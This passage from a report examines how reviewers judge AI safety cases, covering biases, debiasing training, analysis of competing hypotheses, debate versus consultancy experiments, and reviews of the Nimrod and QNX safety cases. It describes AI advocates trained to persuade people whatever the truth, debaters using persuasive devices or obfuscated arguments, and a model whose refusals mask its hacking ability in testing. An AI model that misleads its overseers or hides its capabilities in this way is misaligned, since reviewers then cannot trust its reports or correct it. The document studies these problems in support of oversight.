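- Therefore, some oak trees lose their leaves in autumn.

All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid because the premises could be true even if no oak lost its leaves. The flaw is obvious if you change "lose their leaves in autumn" to "grow on the sea bed", since some plants grow there but no oak does. People who accept the first version because they find its conclusion believable are showing belief bias.

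Myside bias is the tendency to judge an argument more favourably when one supports or wants its conclusion. It differs from belief bias, which depends on whether people think the conclusion is true. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and use evidence in a one-sided way, which the psychologist Raymond Nickerson describes as usually unwitting.

A company's own reviewers are susceptible to all three biases. They have probably seen earlier models released without disaster, so they easily believe the next one is safe enough. Their colleagues built the system, and their employer will earn money from it. The reviewers also choose which tests to repeat and which records to open, and may stop looking once the results are reassuring. Outside critics can have the opposite bias, since someone who already thinks a company is reckless will readily believe a weak objection to its safety case.

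### Checking less when the answer looks right

An experiment suggests how confirmation bias can keep people from noticing an error. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a data task to applicants for research posts at the World Bank. Applicants first read about six real trials in which pupils learned more when teachers matched lessons to the pupils' level. They then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar programme. An accompanying guide explained that 99 stood for a missing test score. Anyone who overlooked this would treat missing scores as real scores of 99.

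The researchers arranged the data so that, on the first question about the programme's effect, half the applicants would see a benefit and the other half would see harm if they missed the mistake. A correct analysis showed almost no effect. Only 7.8% of the applicants who would have seen the expected benefit caught the mistake. Unexpected harm raised the detection rate by about 1.4 percentage points, or 18%. Applicants with stronger coding skills caught the mistake more often, but there was no sign that the unexpected result affected them less.

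The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The researchers' planned comparison gave a similar estimate, but it could easily be due to chance. Adding an unplanned comparison gave a more precise estimate, on the border of statistical significance. The difference is also small, since about nine in ten applicants missed the mistake whichever result they saw.

The mistake is much like the one in the invented safety case, where testers counted refusals as failures. The resulting score of zero out of 40 was also what the company expected and hoped for. Ferman and Finamor suspect that people also check favourable results less carefully, but they tested only expected results.

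### An hour with a detective game

A 2005 report to the US president found that intelligence analysts who were convinced Iraq had weapons of mass destruction tended to discount evidence that it did not. A US intelligence research agency later funded two experiments on training to reduce such biases, which Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) describe in *Debiasing Decisions*.

In the first experiment, some participants spent about an hour playing a computer game in which they searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that revealed their biases. After each of the three levels, experts in the game explained the biases, and players received feedback on their decisions and did practice problems. Other participants watched a 30-minute video that had acted examples and advice, such as to consider alternative explanations, but no practice or feedback.

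The training covered confirmation bias, bias blind spot (the belief that one is less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining someone's behaviour by their personality while overlooking their situation). Of the 243 people who completed the training, 196 took a further test eight weeks later. The table gives the reduction in each bias as an effect size (d).

| | Game: straight after | Game: 8 weeks | Video: straight after | Video: 8 weeks |
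|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| All three combined | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

These are large effects for an hour of training. However, the game's effect on confirmation bias, which is probably the most important of the three biases for a reviewer, had nearly halved after eight weeks. The game covered only three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test, but players also improved on the other three.

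A second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases: relying too heavily on the first figure one sees, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, and assuming that other people think as one does. The combined effect after 12 weeks was 1.16 for the game and 1.07 for the video.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test several times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which people who had watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though less than people who had played training games.

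In the first experiment, the video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. Scores on a test of this knowledge rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 with the video, and from 36 to 59 with the game. But the game reduced the biases more. A course that teaches reviewers the names and definitions of biases, and then tests them on these, could therefore look successful without changing their decisions much.

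### A race on a cold day

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the detective game had any effect outside the laboratory. The test used a business school case about motor racing, which is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed.

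In the case, each student leads a racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost, while racing looks attractive as long as the engine is unlikely to fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed in earlier races and suggests no clear pattern on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the day's cold weather.

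The case resembles a deployment decision. The student must choose whether to go ahead, and there are strong commercial reasons to do so. The damaging evidence is split between two places in the document, and nothing prompts the reader to look for a flaw. The 290 students, all taking graduate business degrees at HEC Paris, had no reason to connect the case with the game. They worked on the case in an ordinary class, and those who had already played the game had done so an average of 18 days earlier.

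Among students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. Sellier and colleagues originally described this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal society's website now gives 19%, which matches the percentages. The game seems to have dissuaded about one in five students who would otherwise have raced, but most trained students still made the wrong choice. The effect showed no clear sign of fading. Among students who had trained within the previous 11 days, 57% raced, compared with 63% of those who had trained six to seven weeks earlier, a difference well within the range of chance.

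Students chose their own training sessions rather than being assigned at random, and those who happened to train before the case formed the trained group. This group scored higher than the other on a test of reflective thinking, so its members may have been more careful people to begin with. However, the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores, grades and other differences. It was also at least as large among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, before or after, who probably differed less from one another. The researchers had not preregistered their analysis, so they could have chosen among several ways of doing it after seeing the data.

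Another weakness is that racing was the wrong choice for everyone, so a student who had only become more cautious would look like a better judge. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that their lower confidence did not explain the effect of training. This only partly rules out caution as the explanation, because people can be confident in a cautious decision.

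The students' written reasons also leave the question open, because they fit a change in response bias at least as well as a gain in sensitivity. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but not significantly more reasons against it (1.23 against 1.08). They paid no more attention to temperature than the others. If the game had helped them find the pattern hidden in the two graphs, more of them would probably have written about it. However, the written reasons may not reflect how students actually decided.

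Korteling and colleagues also object that students may have learned a narrow trick, which is to look for evidence against whatever hypothesis is in front of them. This would still be useful for a safety reviewer, because every safety case makes a claim that someone should try to disprove.

### Does debiasing last, and does it transfer?

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had either measured bias at least two weeks after training or tested transfer to realistic decisions in a different setting. Only 12 of the 52 studies they screened qualified. All 12 measured whether the effects lasted, but only Sellier and colleagues' study properly tested transfer. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training would substantially improve people's decisions in real life.

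Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, and they mostly covered the same six biases. Several found benefits after eight or 12 weeks, but none followed people for longer. In three of the four studies that compared playing a game once with playing it twice, the second session reduced bias further. More extensive teaching may have longer-lasting effects, since those of the semester-long classes that Bishop and colleagues studied persisted for 16 months.

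The reviewers also argue that a short course is unlikely to remove many biases, because these come from the way the brain processes information and from habits of thought that helped our ancestors survive. This could explain a failure to transfer, but researchers have run only one proper test and don't yet know whether transfer usually fails. That test found transfer, although its researchers stress in PsyPost, a psychology news site, that it was a single field experiment and needs repeating in other domains.

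### Knowledge does not remove myside bias

If training in specific biases has limited effects, general scientific knowledge might protect people better. In research from 2024, psychologists in Finland asked 1,325 adults to rate how well arguments were justified. The arguments covered five divisive topics, including nuclear power, immigration and euthanasia, and 50 of them were fallacies, half on each side of the issue. One was that the world should not increase its use of nuclear power because it is unnatural to split atomic nuclei by force.

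Participants were told to be objective and to think only about the quality of the justification, but they still rated fallacies as better justified when the fallacies matched their attitudes. This was true at every level of scientific literacy and among both analytical and intuitive thinkers.

Most of the study's measures of cognitive sophistication were still associated with better fallacy detection. The best predictors were skill in scientific reasoning and actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to change one's views when the evidence goes against them. It therefore makes sense to look for reviewers with these qualities, though they may still be more lenient towards arguments for their own side.

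The study cannot show whether teaching people to reason scientifically would make them better at spotting fallacies, because it compared people who already differed in that skill. It also included 20 strong arguments only as filler, so some people who gave fallacies low ratings may have rated all arguments harshly.

Courses on bias also assume that people want to correct their biases once they know about them. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people sometimes feel justified in holding a morally desirable belief even when they think they lack evidence for it. A reviewer convinced that a new model will speed up the search for cancer treatments might knowingly give its safety case the benefit of the doubt. Another reviewer might reject a good safety case because they think it is wrong to build such systems at all.

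### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Training can also teach people a procedure to follow instead of trying to change how they think. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the important evidence, then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for their first idea.

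For the 40 practice intrusions in the invented safety case, a reviewer using the method might produce this table:

| Evidence | The model lacks the ability | The model has the ability, but its training makes it refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It refused 31 tasks | Fits | Fits |
| It attempted the other nine and failed | Fits | Counts against |

The refusals fit both explanations, so they can't help a reviewer choose between them. The company's claim therefore rests on only nine of the 40 attempts. Much of the difficulty is that a reviewer would realize this only after reading the appendix and thinking of the second explanation.

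The method has had disappointing results in trials. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested it on professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis, and found that it reduced confirmation bias only among those without that experience. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had recently learned the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its final probability estimates. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not, and found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, so the trial is better evidence of what happens when people are taught the method than of how well it works when applied fully.

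A simpler procedure may help with belief bias. Shaw (1996) found that when people criticise an argument, they tend to question whether its premises are true and pay less attention to whether the premises support the conclusion. They did better when asked to rate the truth of the premises and their support for the conclusion separately. A review form could ask for both ratings, and reviewers would need very little training to use it.

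### Pay, loyalty, deadlines and rank

A training course doesn't change a reviewer's incentives, such as a bonus that depends on a release date. Ferman and Finamor point out that checking takes effort, and that people's willingness to make that effort may depend on their incentives as well as their expectations. They suggest that researchers might check their code more thoroughly if they had to publish it or submit it for review. But Morewedge and colleagues warn that stronger incentives can make a bias worse when people don't know how to correct it, and they recommend training alongside better incentives.

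Deadlines can make good training useless. A reviewer who has two days to read a hundred-page safety case will have little time to come up with rival explanations, however well trained they are. Loyalty to colleagues is also hard to train away, and a reviewer may reasonably fear that rejecting a friend's work will damage the friendship. These pressures depend largely on how independent reviewers are of the people whose work they judge.

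The students in the racing case decided alone and nobody could overrule them, but in the real Challenger decision, managers overruled the engineers. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather. They had reached the right conclusion, but their charts left out the flights on which the seals had not been damaged, so training in how to test a hypothesis might have helped them make a stronger case. NASA officials challenged their advice, and a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend the launch without giving the engineers a vote.

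## Can people judge arguments made by a skilled human or AI advocate?

The Thiokol engineers were right about the cold, but they did not convince the managers who made the decision. Lawyers and salespeople practise being convincing whether or not they are right, and a company can accidentally train an AI system to do the same by rewarding answers that people approve of. In studies that trained people to reject flawed arguments, most of the flaws were honest mistakes or errors that researchers planted without trying to hide them. A skilled advocate's arguments may be much harder to judge.

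### Why an optimised argument differs from an honest mistake

An advocate can choose which kind of flaw an argument contains, while an author who makes an honest mistake doesn't. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of arithmetic errors but only 20% of unstated false assumptions. If honest authors make the two errors equally often, the reviewer catches 55% of their flawed arguments. An advocate who has watched the reviewer at work will get the arithmetic right and rely on unstated false assumptions, so the reviewer will catch only 20% of the advocate's flawed arguments. Training the reviewer to catch every arithmetic error would raise the figure for honest authors to 60% but make no difference against the advocate.

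An advocate can mislead people without intending to. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that an AI system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Training reinforces the answers people approve, including any errors they didn't notice.

An ordinary explanation can make an AI judge more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. Adding a plain justification to the answer lowered these rates to 30% and 13%. The models' average d′ did not clearly change, so the justifications mainly shifted their response bias towards acceptance. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about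 the same effect as plain justifications. People may respond differently, but a reviewer who uses an AI model to screen a safety case could inherit its leniency.

### How debate and consultancy work

Debate is a procedure in which two advocates argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran it in four steps:

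1. The judge reads a claim, decides whether it is true and gives a confidence rating.
2. One AI debater argues that the claim is true and another that it is false. Both have sources they can cite.
3. In each of three rounds, both debaters speak, and the judge can then question either of them.
4. The judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence rating and written reasons.

In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. A board that reads a developer's safety case with nobody to argue the other side is in much the same position as the judge.

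Irving and Askell explain the appeal of debate with an example about choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The first debater has no answer and loses. You can judge this debate without knowing anything about passports beforehand or thinking of other objections to Bali yourself. A skilled opponent would have used a stronger objection if there had been one, so a short exchange is also evidence about the arguments that the debaters didn't make.

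Debate works only if the judge is good enough. Irving and Askell suspect there is a threshold above which debate would make up for a judge's limitations and below which debaters would learn to exploit them, but they admit that this is only an intuition.

One hope is that researchers can find or train "superjudges", modelled on superforecasters, the amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy, and the benefit lasted a year or two. But judges of AI arguments often won't find out whether they were right, as forecasters eventually do.

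Irving and Askell also describe informal debates in which experts in theoretical computer science argued before laypeople. In one, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar. This person had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised. In another, the judge could ask questions at any point, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest expert. These were only two debates, on different questions, so they are weak evidence that asking questions helped.

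### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater can point out a flaw only after finding it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater could find with any realistic amount of computation.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of similar size. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and states for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. The honest debater knows that one is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But to say which one, they would have to locate a factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time for a number this size. A random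 challenge would succeed one time in a million. To the judge, the honest debater looks like someone who dislikes the conclusion but can't say what is wrong with the argument.

In this example, the honest debater could still win by explaining the quick test. Other questions may have no such shortcut, or may have one that the judge can't follow. A safety case can have the same structure if it lists hundreds of routes to a disaster and claims that each is closed. An outside expert might have good reason to believe one is open without being able to say which.

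A newer form of debate is designed to deal with this problem. One debater breaks a conclusion down into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Buhl and colleagues believe this makes obfuscation a losing strategy, as long as small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer. If small changes would change it, the procedure gives no answer. That would probably happen with the million ranges, because a one-in-a-million doubt about each statement adds up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The procedure also still needs human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough.

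### Does a second advocate help?

In the earlier experiments that Buhl and colleagues summarize, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage.

Rahman and colleagues tested debate using factual claims about COVID-19, a subject likely to produce myside bias. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims on topics such as masks in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

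| Correct verdicts | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Most of this difference came from judges with mainstream views, who became less accurate after consultancy. The difference among sceptical judges could easily be due to chance.

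When judges started with the right answer and a lone consultant argued for the wrong one, about half of them ended up wrong. Across all the consultancies, the published figures imply that judges rejected 37% of arguments for wrong answers and 16% of arguments for right ones, which is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. According to signal detection theory, someone with that sensitivity who compares a right argument with a wrong one should choose the right one about 68% of the time. Judges were right about 70% of the time after debates, so debate may have helped mainly by giving them something to compare each argument with, rather than by making its flaws easier to see.

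The judges each completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, so they had some practice. But the experiment compared these two procedures, and these results don't show whether judges improved from one session to the next.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51% to 49% in the consultancy group. Each judge saw only one debate, so judges had no chance to learn from one debate to the next.

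The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but the judges were still unreliable. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 people, and 58% correct in a group that small is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final lead of nine points over the consultancy group could be due to chance. Verdicts given with more confidence after the debate were more often right. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

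### When one debater uses persuasive devices

The debaters in these studies argued for assigned answers, but nobody had tailored their style to people's known weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested such tailoring in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four devices: anchoring (building on what the reader had heard first), fallacious reasoning, jargon or extra length. The researchers gave the devices to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so that they could separate the effect of the devices from the effect of being right.

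On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone because only about 75 people saw each device.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and of none in the opposite direction. The estimate therefore applies to devices chosen by testing them on other judges, not to jargon or length in general. An advocate who wanted to win might choose devices the same way.

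It is also unclear whether the devices worked for both speakers. When neither side used one, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. That share fell to 50% when the second speaker used a device, but it did not rise when the first speaker used one (67%). Only 72 people judged the debates without devices, so this pattern may be due to chance.

Even without manipulation, the judges were right only about 51% of the time, and their accuracy across all debates was 52%. Speaking order mattered more than any device. Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The task was designed to be hard, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original puzzle had suspected most. Judges also never saw the story, so they could not check the debaters' claims about it. Rahman and colleagues' judges heard debaters who cited sources,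 which may partly explain their better results.

People who said they had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others. Neither debate experience nor familiarity with a device consistently protected people against it. Everyone completed the same practice round, with immediate feedback and an explanation of how to compare the two sides, so the study can't show whether the practice round made a difference.

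Judges could hardly tell when a debater was using a device. They reported biased argument in 55% of the debates where a debater used one and 49% of the others, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2. The 88 judges who correctly named the side using a device chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit, because that side was as likely as the other to be telling the truth.

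### Do people stop trusting an adviser that has been wrong?

A reviewer who can't judge an argument might still be able to judge whether its source is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to do this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for.

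The third of their four experiments involved 420 students. The assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each question. About half the students had conversations with the assistant, and the table shows how many of them it persuaded to abandon their correct answer.

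| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did not make the assistant less persuasive. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback taught students to distrust the bad assistant, but it also seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one. After watching it get four answers right, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been 95% sure of. A developer whose earlier safety cases all turned out well could benefit from the same trust when it submits a bad one.

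The feedback seems to have taught students more about whether to trust the assistant than about how to judge its arguments. It had a similar effect on the other students, who received only a hint naming an answer, with no reasoning to assess. Of these students, 25% followed the last hint if the earlier ones had been right, compared with 6% if they had been wrong. In the first experiment, the assistant's last argument was right about half the time. Students who had learned to distrust the assistant had, in effect, changed their response bias towards one source. They were no better at telling its true claims from its false ones than students whose assistant had been reliable, and by one measure they were worse.

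People still showed some ability to tell whether an adviser was arguing for the truth. In the fourth experiment, where participants received feedback and had strong opinions on the questions, human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. AI advisers persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. These rates correspond to a d′ (a measure of how well participants told the two cases apart) of about 0.8 for human advisers and 0.4 for AI advisers, although the difference could be due to chance.

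None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to a course in judging arguments, so they don't test Irving and Askell's hope that training could produce superjudges. Jones and colleagues came closest by randomly assigning feedback. That feedback came within minutes and was always correct, but safety reviewers would rarely get feedback like it. A review board may wait years to learn whether a safety case was sound, or never find out.

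### Is checking an argument easier than producing one?

Much of the hope for debate depends on people being able to check arguments they could never have produced. For example, it may be impossible for anyone to find the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number, but given those factors, a computer can instantly multiply them and prove that the number isn't prime.

Debate could extend this advantage to arguments too long for a judge to read. In a game that Irving and Askell describe, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it must decide which it is. Each player may reveal one pixel at the end, and can lie about everything else. If the liar claims that one spot is a cat's ear, the honest player asks what is next to it, and keeps narrowing the disagreement until a single pixel can settle it. The honest player usually won in informal play. Computer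 scientists have shown that, with perfect debaters and a suitable form of cross-examination, a judge with limited time could settle some problems whose written solutions would be far too long to read.

Real debaters are not perfect, and it is unclear whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power. The prime number example also counts against debate, because if a dishonest debater presents the list of a million ranges, finding the false statement is about as hard as finding the factors. Irving and Askell add that a debate is useless unless the judge can check some of the facts. Even with the material in front of them, the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors in papers whose text did not distract them.

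Which side is right probably depends on the claim. One example is enough to show that something exists, but showing that it doesn't exist requires ruling out every possibility. Safety arguments mostly claim that something doesn't exist, such as a wording that will get a model to help with an intrusion. A critic who has found such a wording can demonstrate it, and a reviewer needs little skill to see that the safety case has failed. The developer can't establish the safety case with a single demonstration, so reviewers may find a concrete objection easy to check but the safety argument itself very hard.

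Reviewers therefore need to decide in advance what to do when nobody finds a flaw. If they accept every argument that critics fail to refute, they will let obfuscated arguments through. Accepting only what they can verify will also exclude sound arguments that are too complicated to check, which penalizes developers of safe systems.

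## What have reviews of real safety cases found and missed?

Reviews of real safety cases show which flaws people find and how much two readers agree. They can't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because there is no answer key listing the actual flaws. Occasionally an accident or a second review exposes something that earlier readers overlooked. Much of this evidence comes from aviation and other industries that used safety cases long before AI companies did.

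### Two readers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues wanted to know how often real safety arguments contain faulty reasoning. Two of them independently read three public safety cases, chosen partly because outsiders could follow them. Both readers had at least a basic knowledge of fallacies from philosophy. Each noted which reasoning he thought was faulty and why, and the two then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

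The first case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of how to argue that European airspace as a whole is safe. The published tallies give each reviewer's count and the combined total, so we can calculate how many fallacies both men found.

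| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The reviewers agreed on only eight of 45 fallacies. The aircraft separation case repeated the same faulty inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances while reviewer B marked every one. This difference doesn't explain the low overlap, because without that type of fallacy they agreed on four of 29, an even smaller proportion. In the aircraft separation case, each also found two passages of misleading language, but not the same two.

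In many of the fallacies, the reasons given did not bear on the claim. For example, the aircraft separation case claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four reasons were that someone had specified some aspect of the training, but a bad course can also have a detailed specification. The whole-airspace case argued that the airspace was safe because each area within it was safe, which left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring areas. Both reviewers identified this fallacy.

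The radioactive waste case was by far the longest, yet reviewer B had no objections to it. Reviewer A had three, and the two reviewers later agreed that one of these was mistaken. This is some evidence that they could tell better arguments from worse ones, although nobody knows how many flaws the waste case contained.

Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies from five general catalogues to help other reviewers. They sorted the fallacies into eight groups, mostly by the type of argument in which they occur, so a reader checking statistical evidence can go straight to the five mathematical fallacies. They left out deliberate deception, which they assumed safety arguments don't contain, and wishful thinking, since an author is very unlikely to write that a claim is true because they want it to be. That is a fair description of the text, but a developer's wishes can affect which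 tests it runs and reports without any sentence in the argument showing it.

The researchers also planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would judge a set of arguments, some with the list and some without, but the results are hard to find.

### The Nimrod

Some failures of review have little to do with spotting fallacies. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

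BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had finished the aircraft's safety case about eighteen months earlier, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

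BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The inquiry summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* shows that the fire hazard from the hot pipe's duct was in both groups. But at meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly and that they could sign it off.

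A reviewer can see that a hazard marked "Open" is unresolved without training in logic, but only by reading the list of hazards instead of accepting a presentation about it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave's list of general failings of safety cases included audits that tend to check how a safety case was produced and not what it contains. The people involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and reviewers who already believe a conclusion have little reason to check the details behind it.

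Unlike the reviewers in 2004, Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had killed the crew. His inquiry also can't show how common such failures are, because aircraft that don't crash rarely get an inquiry. There is some reason to think the Nimrod was not unique. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that engineers who treat a safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact and to fall into confirmation bias.

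### Asking how the system could be unsafe

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams how a main claim breaks down into smaller claims and links these to evidence. Chris Hobbs, of the software company BlackBerry QNX, suspected that the notation might encourage bias, because the author starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the argument. In a later paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he cites this experiment for "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. This modest claim concerns people who write safety cases, not those who review them.

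According to the later paper, his company, BlackBerry QNX, prepared safety cases for its operating system in six years between 2010 and 2016, and every one satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 version, the company kept the notation but told its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and then to try to eliminate each of their doubts. They found more than twenty problems that all the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took so long to fix that the company had to submit 13 formal requests to its certification body, each with a plan for fixing a problem.

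One problem involved an automatic check for coding errors. Programmers had to publish the results of this check whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the people preparing the safety case had asked whether programmers followed the rule, and both the programmers and a random audit indicated that they did. In 2018, they instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when programmers had not followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the author did not always publish new results with the revised version. They had been uneasy about this for some time but never had a good opportunity to mention it.

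Changing a question takes far less effort than training a reviewer, so this result is worth testing in a proper trial. Hobbs had no comparison group that spent the same time searching again with the old questions, and he admits that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes. A seventh look at the same product might have found something new whatever the method. Greater suspicion can't explain the result, though, because the engineers investigated each doubt before deciding whether it was a problem, and many came to nothing.

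A specific doubt that would break a step of a safety argument if it were true is called a defeater. Hobbs distinguishes three kinds, which the invented safety case about hacking can illustrate:

- *Rebutting:* the claim is false. For example, an outside researcher has already used the model to break into an industrial network.
- *Undermining:* the evidence is wrong. For example, a tester recorded a successful intrusion as a failure.
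- *Undercutting:* the evidence is accurate but does not support the claim. The 31 refusals that the testers counted as failures are a defeater of this kind.

### How well have engineers tested their methods?

Safety engineers have proposed many other ways to improve safety cases but tested very few of them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. For nine of the methods, Graydon and Holloway found examples where the method gave implausible answers. For two of the other three, the published descriptions had no worked example that they could reproduce and adapt.

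A common fault was that a method could hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a method averages engineers' confidence that they have controlled each of 21 hazards, all equally weighted. If they have fully controlled 20 and done nothing about the last, the score is still 95%, even though one uncontrolled hazard was enough to destroy the Nimrod.

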